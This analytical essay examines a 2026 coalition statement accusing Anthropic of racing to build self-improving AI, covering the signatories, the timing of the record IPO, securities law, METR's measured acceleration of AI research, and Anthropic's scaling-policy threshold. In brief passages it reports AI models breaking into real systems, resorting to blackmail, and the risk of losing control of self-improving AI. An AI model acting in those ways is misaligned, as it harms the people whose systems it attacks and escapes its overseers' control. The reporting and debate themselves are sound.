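Tegmark's institute had organised another unlikely alliance eight months earlier, and that one did make demands. *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies* lists three of them: criminal penalties for AI executives whose systems cause harm, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is consensus that it is safe, and compulsory shutdown mechanisms for all advanced AI. Bannon was Donald Trump's White House chief strategist, and Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 200 organisations also signed.

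The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include religious bodies, parents' groups and trade unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. They also include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI, the Center for Humane Technology, Evitable and the Heat Initiative. Eleven of the 92 people on the later MisAnthropic list lead, work for or founded one of those six, so the MisAnthropic coalition came partly from the earlier one.

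The MisAnthropic Statement brought together people who disagree about AI itself, whereas the Declaration united people who disagree about almost everything except AI. Conservatives, trade unionists and church leaders can back a ban on superintelligence without settling their quarrels over tax or abortion, but an accelerationist could not have signed the Declaration without giving up accelerationism.

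Many protests begin with agreement about what is wrong, so it isn't deceptive for the statement to leave out demands. But the Declaration makes clear what its supporters are asking for, while a politician who wanted to act on the statement would first have to choose between supporters who want different things.

### Signatories with something to gain

The nine founders and investors have the most obvious interests. Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs River AI. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs AI hardware. Joseph Jacks invests in open-source companies through OSS Capital, and Hugging Face benefits when developers choose open models over closed ones like Claude. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund backs safety start-ups, so he might gain from stricter rules that Hotz or Jacks would dislike.

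Writers have their own grievance. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, and Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that get permission for the material they train on. Campaign groups also benefit from the attention that a fight with a famous company brings.

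The website lists job titles, which makes most of these interests easy to spot, but it has no declarations of interest. None of this proves that anyone signed for money. Commercial interests also don't explain the list as a whole well, because most signatories are academics or campaigners with no product that competes with Claude, and the interests of those with competing products differ.

They better explain why the statement names only one company. Hugging Face had a more direct grievance against OpenAI, whose models broke into its systems in July, yet Wolf signed a statement that mentions only Anthropic. The organisers' explanation, that Anthropic alone sells itself as the safe choice, may well have persuaded him. But nearly everyone in the AI business could also sign this statement without criticising their own employer.

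### Who stayed away

No launch-day signatory listed a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. One signatory, Gretchen Krueger, used to be a researcher at OpenAI, but nobody listed Anthropic as a former employer.

Employees of these companies do sometimes sign public statements. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, signed the July letter on slowing automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of those signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, far more than at any other company.

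Anthropic's staff were unusually willing to say in public that the whole industry might need to slow down. Calling their own company unsafe is a much bigger step, and someone who believed it might well resign instead. Even the July letter made people nervous enough that 267 of its signatories, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous. So the absence of Anthropic's staff from the November statement is only weak evidence that they disagree with it, though it does mean that the launch-day signatories were judging the company from outside.

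Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known names on CAIS's 2023 statement, were also not among the 92 who signed on the first day. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation did more than anything else to spread the charge that Anthropic was racing, did not sign that day either, nor did Steven Adler, who had relayed much harsher opinions of the company. Some may have signed later, and others may never have been asked.

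Hendrycks says some AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but did not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding.

The claim is plausible. AI safety is a small field that depends on a few donors, and some of those donors have ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both major donors to safety work, were early investors in the company. Moskovitz's fortune funds the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Groups that test AI models also need companies to give them access. If a group like METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, denounced Anthropic, it might have more trouble arranging its next evaluation.

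Still, outsiders can't check the claim without the groups' names, and the fear can't have been universal. Open Philanthropy provided most of CAIS's money in 2023, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, yet the leaders of CAIS and the institute both signed. A full account would also include the people CAIS approached who refused to sign because they thought the statement was wrong. Hendrycks has an obvious reason to talk about silent supporters and much less reason to talk about those who disagreed.

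Some safety researchers probably did refuse on the merits. Mowshowitz wrote in October that a person's view of Anthropic depends on how hard they think it is to make AI safe. Anthropic looks very good to people who think care and competent management are enough, because it has more of both than most companies. To people who think the problem is much harder than that, he wrote, "things look rather grim for everyone". People in the first group have little reason to sign. Those in the second might also hesitate, because it is odd to accuse only one laboratory if every laboratory is failing.

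### Is it a bad bargain?

People who fear AI have good reason to be uneasy about this alliance. Verdon and Soares both want Anthropic to lose influence, but they hope for opposite things afterwards. If the statement weakens the lab that talks most about danger and its customers move to rivals that talk about it less, accelerationists will have lost very little, but safety advocates may have helped teach the whole industry that a company suffers for admitting risks.

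Elmore would reply that Anthropic's reputation does more harm than its caution does good, because it persuades the public that someone responsible is in charge. Whether she is right depends on what people do once they stop trusting Anthropic. They might demand that governments restrain every laboratory, as she hopes, or conclude that all talk of AI safety is marketing. The second reaction would suit Verdon far better than Elmore. To support that conclusion, accelerationists can now point out that leading safety campaigners also accuse Anthropic of using safety as a brand.

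The accelerationists also took a risk by signing a text that treats racing to build self-improving AI as a fault, because anyone who later argues for banning the race can quote it against them. They could answer that they objected only to the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. But Anthropic could close that gap by racing less or by warning less, and the signatories disagree on which they would prefer.

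## The timing, one day before Anthropic's shares began trading

Anthropic had been moving toward a stock market listing for almost six months when the MisAnthropic Statement appeared. On 1 June it submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It made the S-1 public on 26 October and filed an amended version on 10 November, with a disclosure about AI speeding up its own research. On Wednesday 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares and CAIS published the statement. Trading began the next day.

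The date was almost certainly deliberate. The statement lists investors first among the people it says Anthropic courts with its safety branding, and the first of CAIS's three charges concerns what the company told them. But it was late to try to change their minds. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before its road show, when managers pitch the shares to large investors. Fifteen days after 26 October was 10 November, so the road show probably filled the week before the 18th, and most large investors would have decided by the end of it.

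The day before trading began was a much better time to reach journalists, who were about to write about Anthropic anyway. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) was online by about 5 p.m. New York time. Its headline presents the statement as a warning about the share sale, though the three-sentence statement never mentions the sale.

### The largest share sale on record

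Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. The previous record for an IPO was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion through a private placement, selling shares directly to chosen investors. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the public was buying only about 5% of it. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that the company set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for individual investors.

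The shares first traded at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which briefly made Anthropic worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. Fortune reported the next day that the shares were close to their offer price again.

The company's value is harder to state, because journalists reported different valuations at the same closing price. Nolan gives about $1.76 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion, more than a quarter less. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives the number of shares used to calculate it.

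| Moment | Share price | Reported value of the company | Shares this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83 | $1.5 trillion | About 18 billion |
| Opening trades, 19 November | $111.50 | More than $2 trillion | About 18 billion |
| Close, 19 November (Nolan) | $97 | $1.76 trillion | About 18 billion |
| Close, 19 November (Bhuiyan) | $97 | $1.3 trillion | About 13 billion |

The larger count probably includes options and other shares that staff have earned or been promised but do not yet own. Nolan wrote on 28 November that Anthropic's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, apparently a loss of more than 40% in nine days, but the actual fall in the share price depends on which count that figure uses. With the larger count, the shares had dropped to about $55, a third below the $83 offer price, while the smaller count puts them at about $75, only a tenth below it.

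The sale also made Anthropic's staff rich. Each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, NPR reports, and the 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reason to apply pressure. Anthropic faced commercial pressure before the listing, but its staff could not see from a daily share price how much money caution had cost.

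### Why a share sale gives critics leverage

A private company that falsely boasts about its safety risks little more than its reputation, but one selling shares to the public also risks being sued. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can claim their losses if the registration document contained a false statement about something important, or left out a fact whose absence made the rest misleading. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have to take seriously any argument that its conduct does not match its safety claims.

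This leverage has limits, because American courts often treat vague self-praise as "puffery" that no sensible investor would rely on. A judge would probably put a "safety-first" culture in that category. A specific promise, such as a commitment to stop training a model under stated conditions, would carry more legal risk if it proved false. The statement is mostly about Anthropic's image, so it provides less leverage than CAIS's press release, which names a particular commitment and the month the company dropped it.

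Securities law also restricts what a company can say while it is selling shares, so that it cannot raise demand with claims that are missing from the prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors. Anthropic's 1 June notice, for example, is two short paragraphs long and does not describe the business. It cites Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned sale only in bare terms. The rules loosen once the S-1 is public, but a careless remark can still cause trouble. In 2004 Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy that came out just before their company's share sale, and Google had to add the whole article to its prospectus.

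CAIS and its fellow signatories faced no such restrictions. They could call Anthropic reckless, but if Anthropic had replied that day that its models were safe, the reply might have become evidence in a shareholder lawsuit. That risk puts a company with a good answer at a disadvantage, but it also lets a company without one keep quiet while people assume its lawyers insisted.

### What Anthropic told investors about the risks

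In September, before Anthropic's S-1 was public, financial journalists were already wondering how the company's lawyers would handle human extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described "We might cause the end of civilization" as "a doozy of a risk factor". The commentary site The State of AI noted that Evan Hubinger had just published his 10% estimate of the risk of extinction, so if Anthropic played down the danger, one of its own experts would be on record contradicting the filing. The site expected the lawyers to replace extinction with milder language about catastrophic and societal risk.

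About 100 of the prospectus's 335 pages deal with risks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). The company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks" from advanced AI "if not developed and deployed responsibly", as quoted by NPR. That condition makes the danger depend on who builds AI and how, which is the founders' reason for building it themselves.

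In another passage, Anthropic tells investors that there is "no assurance" that its safeguards will be good enough, that it will recognise which abilities need restricting, or that its restrictions will hold.

Neither passage shows how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus, partly because investors find it hard to sue over something they were warned about. A frank warning therefore informs investors and protects the company, but it does much less for everyone else. As The State of AI points out, securities law is written as if the worst outcome were losing money, and most of the people an AI disaster could kill will never have owned Anthropic shares.

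Anthropic also warned investors that its views on safety could make it a political target. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the possible consequences Anthropic described, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and enforcement that similar rivals might escape. The company reported several existing disputes with Washington, including its court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. It also told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue doing both.

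President Trump had attacked Amodei on social media in September, sarcastically calling him a "perfect little angel", though the filing does not name Trump. The backlash Anthropic described to investors was mainly the kind that comes from politicians who dislike its safety advocacy. Three weeks later, the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement attacked the company for caring too little about safety.

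### Pressure from public officials

For a month before the statement, officials had been asking harder questions than its signatories did. In mid-October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who helps oversee city workers' pensions, wrote to Amodei asking him to delay the share sale, but Anthropic went ahead with it. Levine cited growing concerns about safety and security, according to AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* adds governance and the pace of development.

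In the week of the sale, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Amodei and his board. All five states are run by Democrats. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026), a Chinese account based on American coverage, sets out what they wanted before trading began:

- An explanation of how Anthropic would manage the existential risks it warns about, including loss of control over its models and models that resort to blackmail or break into real systems.
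- More power for shareholders to hold the company to account, including an end date for the founders' special voting rights and more information about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.
- A commitment to publish reports on what delaying a model would do to revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profits.

The request for reports on delays is the cleverest of these. Amodei says he wants AI development to slow down, but a company valued at $1.5 trillion has to grow quickly to justify its price. If Anthropic published an estimate of what a three-month delay would cost, outsiders could see how strong the temptation to avoid one was. Investors who bought shares anyway would also find it harder to complain about a delay, so the report might make it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. Any estimate would be rough, though, and would interest rivals.

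Giving shareholders more power is a less obvious way to improve safety. The officials look after the pensions of teachers, police officers and firefighters, and they reasonably want a say in a company those pensions may depend on. But Anthropic says its unusual structure protects its safety mission from short-term commercial pressure, and most shareholders want profits. Giving every shareholder a vote could make the company more accountable but less willing to hold back a lucrative model.

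Laura Montoya, New Mexico's treasurer, called the requests a bare minimum and said every AI company should meet them before selling shares to the public. Holding every company to that standard is fairer than singling out Anthropic, although Anthropic was the first major AI laboratory to face it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is expected to become chair of the Senate Banking Committee in January, also asked Anthropic for explanations before the sale.

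Trading began on schedule, and the dispute turned to stock indexes, the lists of shares that many pension and savings funds copy automatically. On 7 December, financial officials from five Democratic-run states asked Nasdaq and FTSE Russell to delay adding Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026). Nasdaq plans to add it to the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares, whatever their managers think of Anthropic's safety record, so many savers will become part-owners of the company without choosing to.

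### The protest at headquarters

On 19 November, while Anthropic's founders were celebrating at Nasdaq in New York, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). There was another protest in New York. Nolan says the San Francisco crowd demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. KQED's reporters say only some of the protesters called for a ban, and they heard a wider range of worries, including that AI shares may be a bubble.

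Jacob Coxon and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke to the demonstrators. Coxon had not signed the statement the day before, but he stood outside his former employer's office and called for a slowdown. The crowd of a hundred people was small for San Francisco. It mattered mostly because photographs of it, with a former employee at the microphone, appeared in the news on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

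### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. The closest thing to a reply was Amodei's remarks at Nasdaq the next morning, before he rang the ceremonial bell, though he did not mention the statement. He said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, and promised that the company would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure.

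Taken literally, this is a strong promise, because it does not depend on what rivals do. But Anthropic decides when it is confident enough, and Amodei gave no test an outsider could apply. He was also telling new shareholders about the company's devotion to safety, the behaviour the signatories had complained about the day before.

Securities law may explain some of Anthropic's silence about the statement, but it can't explain all of it. Anthropic's spokesperson had answered Coxon in September, as City AM reported, when the draft S-1 was already with the regulator. In October, weeks before the sale, Amodei defended the "race to the top" on X after Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode AI, asked why anyone should trust the company. Anthropic could probably have found a lawful way to reply in November too, but it may have judged that a reply would only give the accusation more publicity.

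### Whether the statement moved demand or the price

Analysts can't measure the statement's effect on Anthropic's share price in the usual way, which is to compare the price just before and just after the news and adjust for the rest of the market. The shares had no market price before the statement came out. The earliest figure is the $83 that the company set the same day, and there is no way to know what price it would have set without the statement.

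Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, which is about average for a new listing, so the rise does not show that investors were unconcerned by the statement. Companies usually price new shares a little low so that the first buyers make a profit. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has calculated that since 1980, newly listed American shares have risen by almost 19% on average on their first day. US share indexes also hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The rise might have been larger without the slump, the statement, or both.

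The later fall doesn't show that the statement worked, either. AI shares had been selling off since at least 10 November, and Anthropic's critics included people whom fund managers are more used to listening to. On the morning of the 18th, Johnson (2026) was already describing investors' worries about the company's business model and finances in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*. The company sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion valuation that Law360 mentioned in October, but a falling market would explain that gap as well as the criticism would.

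The statement also contained little that was new to investors. The press had covered the change to Anthropic's safety policy in February, and the prospectus described the dangers of AI in more detail than the three-sentence statement did. Even an investor who believed every word might not have sold, because a fund manager can see a reason to buy in a company that "races to build it first", however reckless that sounds to someone worried about extinction.

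The banks that handled the sale would have better evidence, because they know whether any large investor reduced or cancelled an order on 18 November, but banks rarely publish such records. Revell describes demand as strong, and no major investor seems to have said publicly that the statement deterred them.

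## The charge that Anthropic races to build self-improving AI

The signatories' first accusation is that Anthropic "races to build it first", meaning self-improving AI, and they contrast this with the company's own warnings.

### The warnings

Anthropic published its fullest warning about recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June 2026, three days after it sent regulators the draft of its S-1. In it, Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark define the term more strictly than Amodei did in September, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet," they write, and they do not think it is inevitable, but they say it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They warn that it might make humans more likely to lose control of AI.

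They are less direct about the concentration of power. They suggest that if AI did most of the work, a company of 100 people could do what now takes 10,000 or even 100,000, and that the same productivity could help an authoritarian government watch its whole population. Amodei had been blunter in January, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He counted AI companies among those who could abuse it.

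In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Amodei gave this speed-up as his first reason for slowing down. He wrote that refusing to build AI might simply leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". The same day, Puel (2026) presented a French version of the essay in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* and asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine, as he plainly was on timing. Two months later, the signatories called his company reckless.

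The signatories therefore describe the warnings accurately and, if anything, too mildly, since by November Anthropic had gone from warning about the technology to asking the whole industry to slow down.

### What Anthropic told investors about it

CAIS says Anthropic pitched recursive self-improvement to stock-market investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely two days after it became public and largely agreed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He summarizes the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Favaro and Clark had used the same phrase in a timeline published in June, for the last stage, where future versions of Claude build and train models themselves.

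This is a critic's paraphrase. A company that tells investors it could fall behind without a technology may be disclosing a risk as much as advertising a strength. But a company that expects to lose without self-improving AI has a strong commercial reason to build it quickly, and Anthropic's managers evidently know that.

Mowshowitz also thought the company had played down the danger. By his reading, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated aligning AI mostly as routine engineering, because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators in but would not slow down alone, which Amodei had already said in public.

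Some observers had also seen the June warning as a sales pitch. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's productivity gains were probably real, but that promoting its progress towards recursive self-improvement was "a more calculated move". He thought the company wanted investors to see it as the leader in a field that needs huge and continuing funding. The timing fits his theory, but Favaro and Clark also spent several paragraphs on reasons the trend might stall, which seems unlikely to attract investors. They may have been both sincere and calculating, since the ability to speed up AI research makes an AI both very valuable and dangerous.

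Anthropic's spending is harder to explain away than its writing. When Nathan Calvin of Encode AI challenged Amodei in October, he listed an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. He added that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered that all this was ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. That answer is partly fair, and Anthropic needs much of the computing power to serve its customers. But the ordinary business of a frontier laboratory is largely to build better models as fast as possible, which is what Calvin was complaining about.

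### What METR measured

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has produced the best outside evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, two weeks before the share sale. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount, staff use of AI, and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

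Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so METR relied heavily on figures that Anthropic supplied.

METR's main measurement uses an index of test scores. A single benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, can't track several years of progress well, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

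| What the figure covers | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison, with other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the scores of unreleased internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models, he writes, could still hold that view. The public therefore learns about an acceleration months after Anthropic's staff do.

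The figure of 1.4 for all developers might mean that Anthropic has sped up more than the rest of the industry, but Bot Mutiny reports two other readings from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither the 1.9 nor the 1.4 shows who is ahead, because a company that starts from behind can improve faster than the leader.

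METR then tried to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. Its staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and they guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80%. Taken literally, that guess means a company whose pace doubled would have sped up by only 20% without AI's help. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and it thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

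One such cause might be a better way of training models. Epoch AI also found that AI progress accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, and it credits reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. But these models first appeared in 2024, well inside METR's baseline period. Their arrival alone can't explain why progress doubled again afterwards, although later improvements to them might.

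### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment before METR published it. METR could freely state its broad conclusions about risk, but says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In some cases METR could not clearly describe what was missing without revealing it.

Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic has found better ways to use AI for AI research, publishing them would speed up the race and give its rivals something worth billions. A careful laboratory and a greedy one would therefore redact much the same pages, so outsiders can learn very little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions.

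The redactions make METR's conclusion harder to check. The public can argue about the index, but METR's staff relied on other evidence that they aren't allowed to show. That evidence may not all support the same conclusion, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment shared the estimate of a doubling. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants legislators to read the full report.

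METR does not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes the estimate somewhat more believable, since people are usually slower to accept numbers that contradict their forecasts.

METR was still inside Anthropic when Amodei called for a slower pace, and headlines noted the contrast. Scripps News ran the Associated Press's report as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It would be unfair to say that Anthropic had broken a promise by then, because seven weeks is a short time to change how a company trains its models, and Amodei had asked for industry-wide limits. But METR found nothing to suggest that the company had begun to slow down on its own.

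### Why twice as fast is not yet a loop

METR measured how fast models improve, but a company can double that speed without being anywhere near a self-sustaining loop. For a loop, each model would also have to bring the next one sooner.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each new model makes a company's research 30% faster, but the easy ideas are used up, so the next model takes 40% more work. If the first model took 12 months, the second will take almost 13 and the third almost 14. Progress slows even though AI does more of the research each time. If the next model takes only 20% more work, the intervals fall from 12 months to about 11, then about 10, and keep shrinking. Mathematically, infinitely many generations would fit into 13 years. The company would run out of chips or electricity before then, but until it did, it would have a real self-improvement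 loop.

In their first generation, the two companies look the same from outside, and an observer who measured their speed that year could not tell which was about to accelerate sharply.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two researchers at METR and seven other economists worked through simple models of how AI might speed up AI research. They wanted to forecast whether AI abilities would accelerate. In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation, examined two limits that might prevent runaway acceleration. A company has limited computing power for experiments, however many AI researchers it has, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought expected both limits to slow progress but thought workarounds plausible, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past.

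Computing power also explains why Anthropic's most impressive figures overstate its overall progress. Favaro and Clark report that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but they admit that this overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought this estimate was somewhat too high.

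A METR researcher guessed in an unpolished July note (METR, 2026) that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. They could think up and code experiments faster, but they would still have to wait for chips to run them. If the same relationship held at other speeds, the staff's fourfold estimate would imply progress a little more than twice as fast. That is close to what METR found by a different method, though both figures are rough.

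People also still decide what to work on. Claude is very good at reaching a goal someone else has set. Anthropic regularly gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In April, Mythos Preview made the code 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

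Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement more directly, by asking it what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong direction. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. That improvement is more worrying, or more exciting, than the score itself. The test does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

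Experts disagree about where this leads. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's assessment should move people towards the first view because, according to Lorica, it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But bottlenecks determine whether there is a one-off doubling or a self-reinforcing loop, and Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

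### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told investors in its amended S-1 that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress.

The figure to watch is a doubling of the pace of progress, or two years of progress in one. Earlier in the year, in the document it published with Mythos, Anthropic put the overall speed-up "well short of" that level. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that models from July had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

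A company can meet the threshold either by observing the acceleration or by expecting it. Anthropic chose the second, saying it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on anything it had observed in current models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had earlier concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed".

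The distinction affects how the company looks. If Anthropic crossed the line because of what it expects, it has given warning in good time. If its existing models had already taken it across, the warning was late, and its staff had been using models with a dangerous ability before the company acknowledged it. METR's estimate of a doubling since October 2025 makes the second reading hard to dismiss. Anthropic could reply that only about 80% of the increase was due to AI, so AI's contribution falls a little short of a doubling. The uncertainties are large enough to leave room for that argument.

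Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training, because in February it dropped the commitment in its 2023 policy to pause unilaterally. The main consequence is that Anthropic must now argue in its risk reports that models this useful to AI research are still safe to develop and use. Outsiders such as METR can then challenge that argument.

The admission still carries weight because Anthropic made it in an S-1, which carries legal liability. The company's lawyers would not have let it claim an expected doubling for effect. Eight days before the signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, the company had told investors that it expected AI to speed up its research dramatically.

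### OpenAI's deadline and the word "first"

OpenAI has been more explicit than Anthropic. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's June timeline dates the equivalent stage "20XX?".

An automated researcher might not be able to build its own successor, because it might still need people to choose its projects or approve its training runs. But it would do much of the work that Favaro and Clark have in mind, and a company with a public deadline for building one is racing in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI's leaders also warn about the danger, and its chief scientist and Altman had both done so that September. Nearly everything in the statement's first sentence would therefore also be true of OpenAI.

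It is also unclear whether Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz wrote in October that it had struggled in the third quarter, when customers found its models less useful in practice than its rivals' models. That is weak evidence of which company has the best unreleased models, and outsiders have no common measure of the share of research that AI does at each laboratory. Calvin's 26%, for example, depends on what Anthropic counts as a task and as "leading" it.

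Anthropic's statements about what it wants are better evidence for "first". After the White House published an accord on superintelligence, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin put the remark on his list, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. But he stood by the idea in the same reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, saying that the forces behind the race to the top were "hugely more effective" when the company was at the frontier.

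In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that the strategy works best for "the leading company", "but being ahead also accelerates the field", which he calls a real tension. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic does not strictly need to win. But a company that believes it does more good by leading will usually try to lead, and its competitors will respond.

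"First" is thus a reasonable description of what Anthropic wants, but it does much less to distinguish Anthropic from other companies, since OpenAI presumably wants to be first too.

### Anthropic's answer

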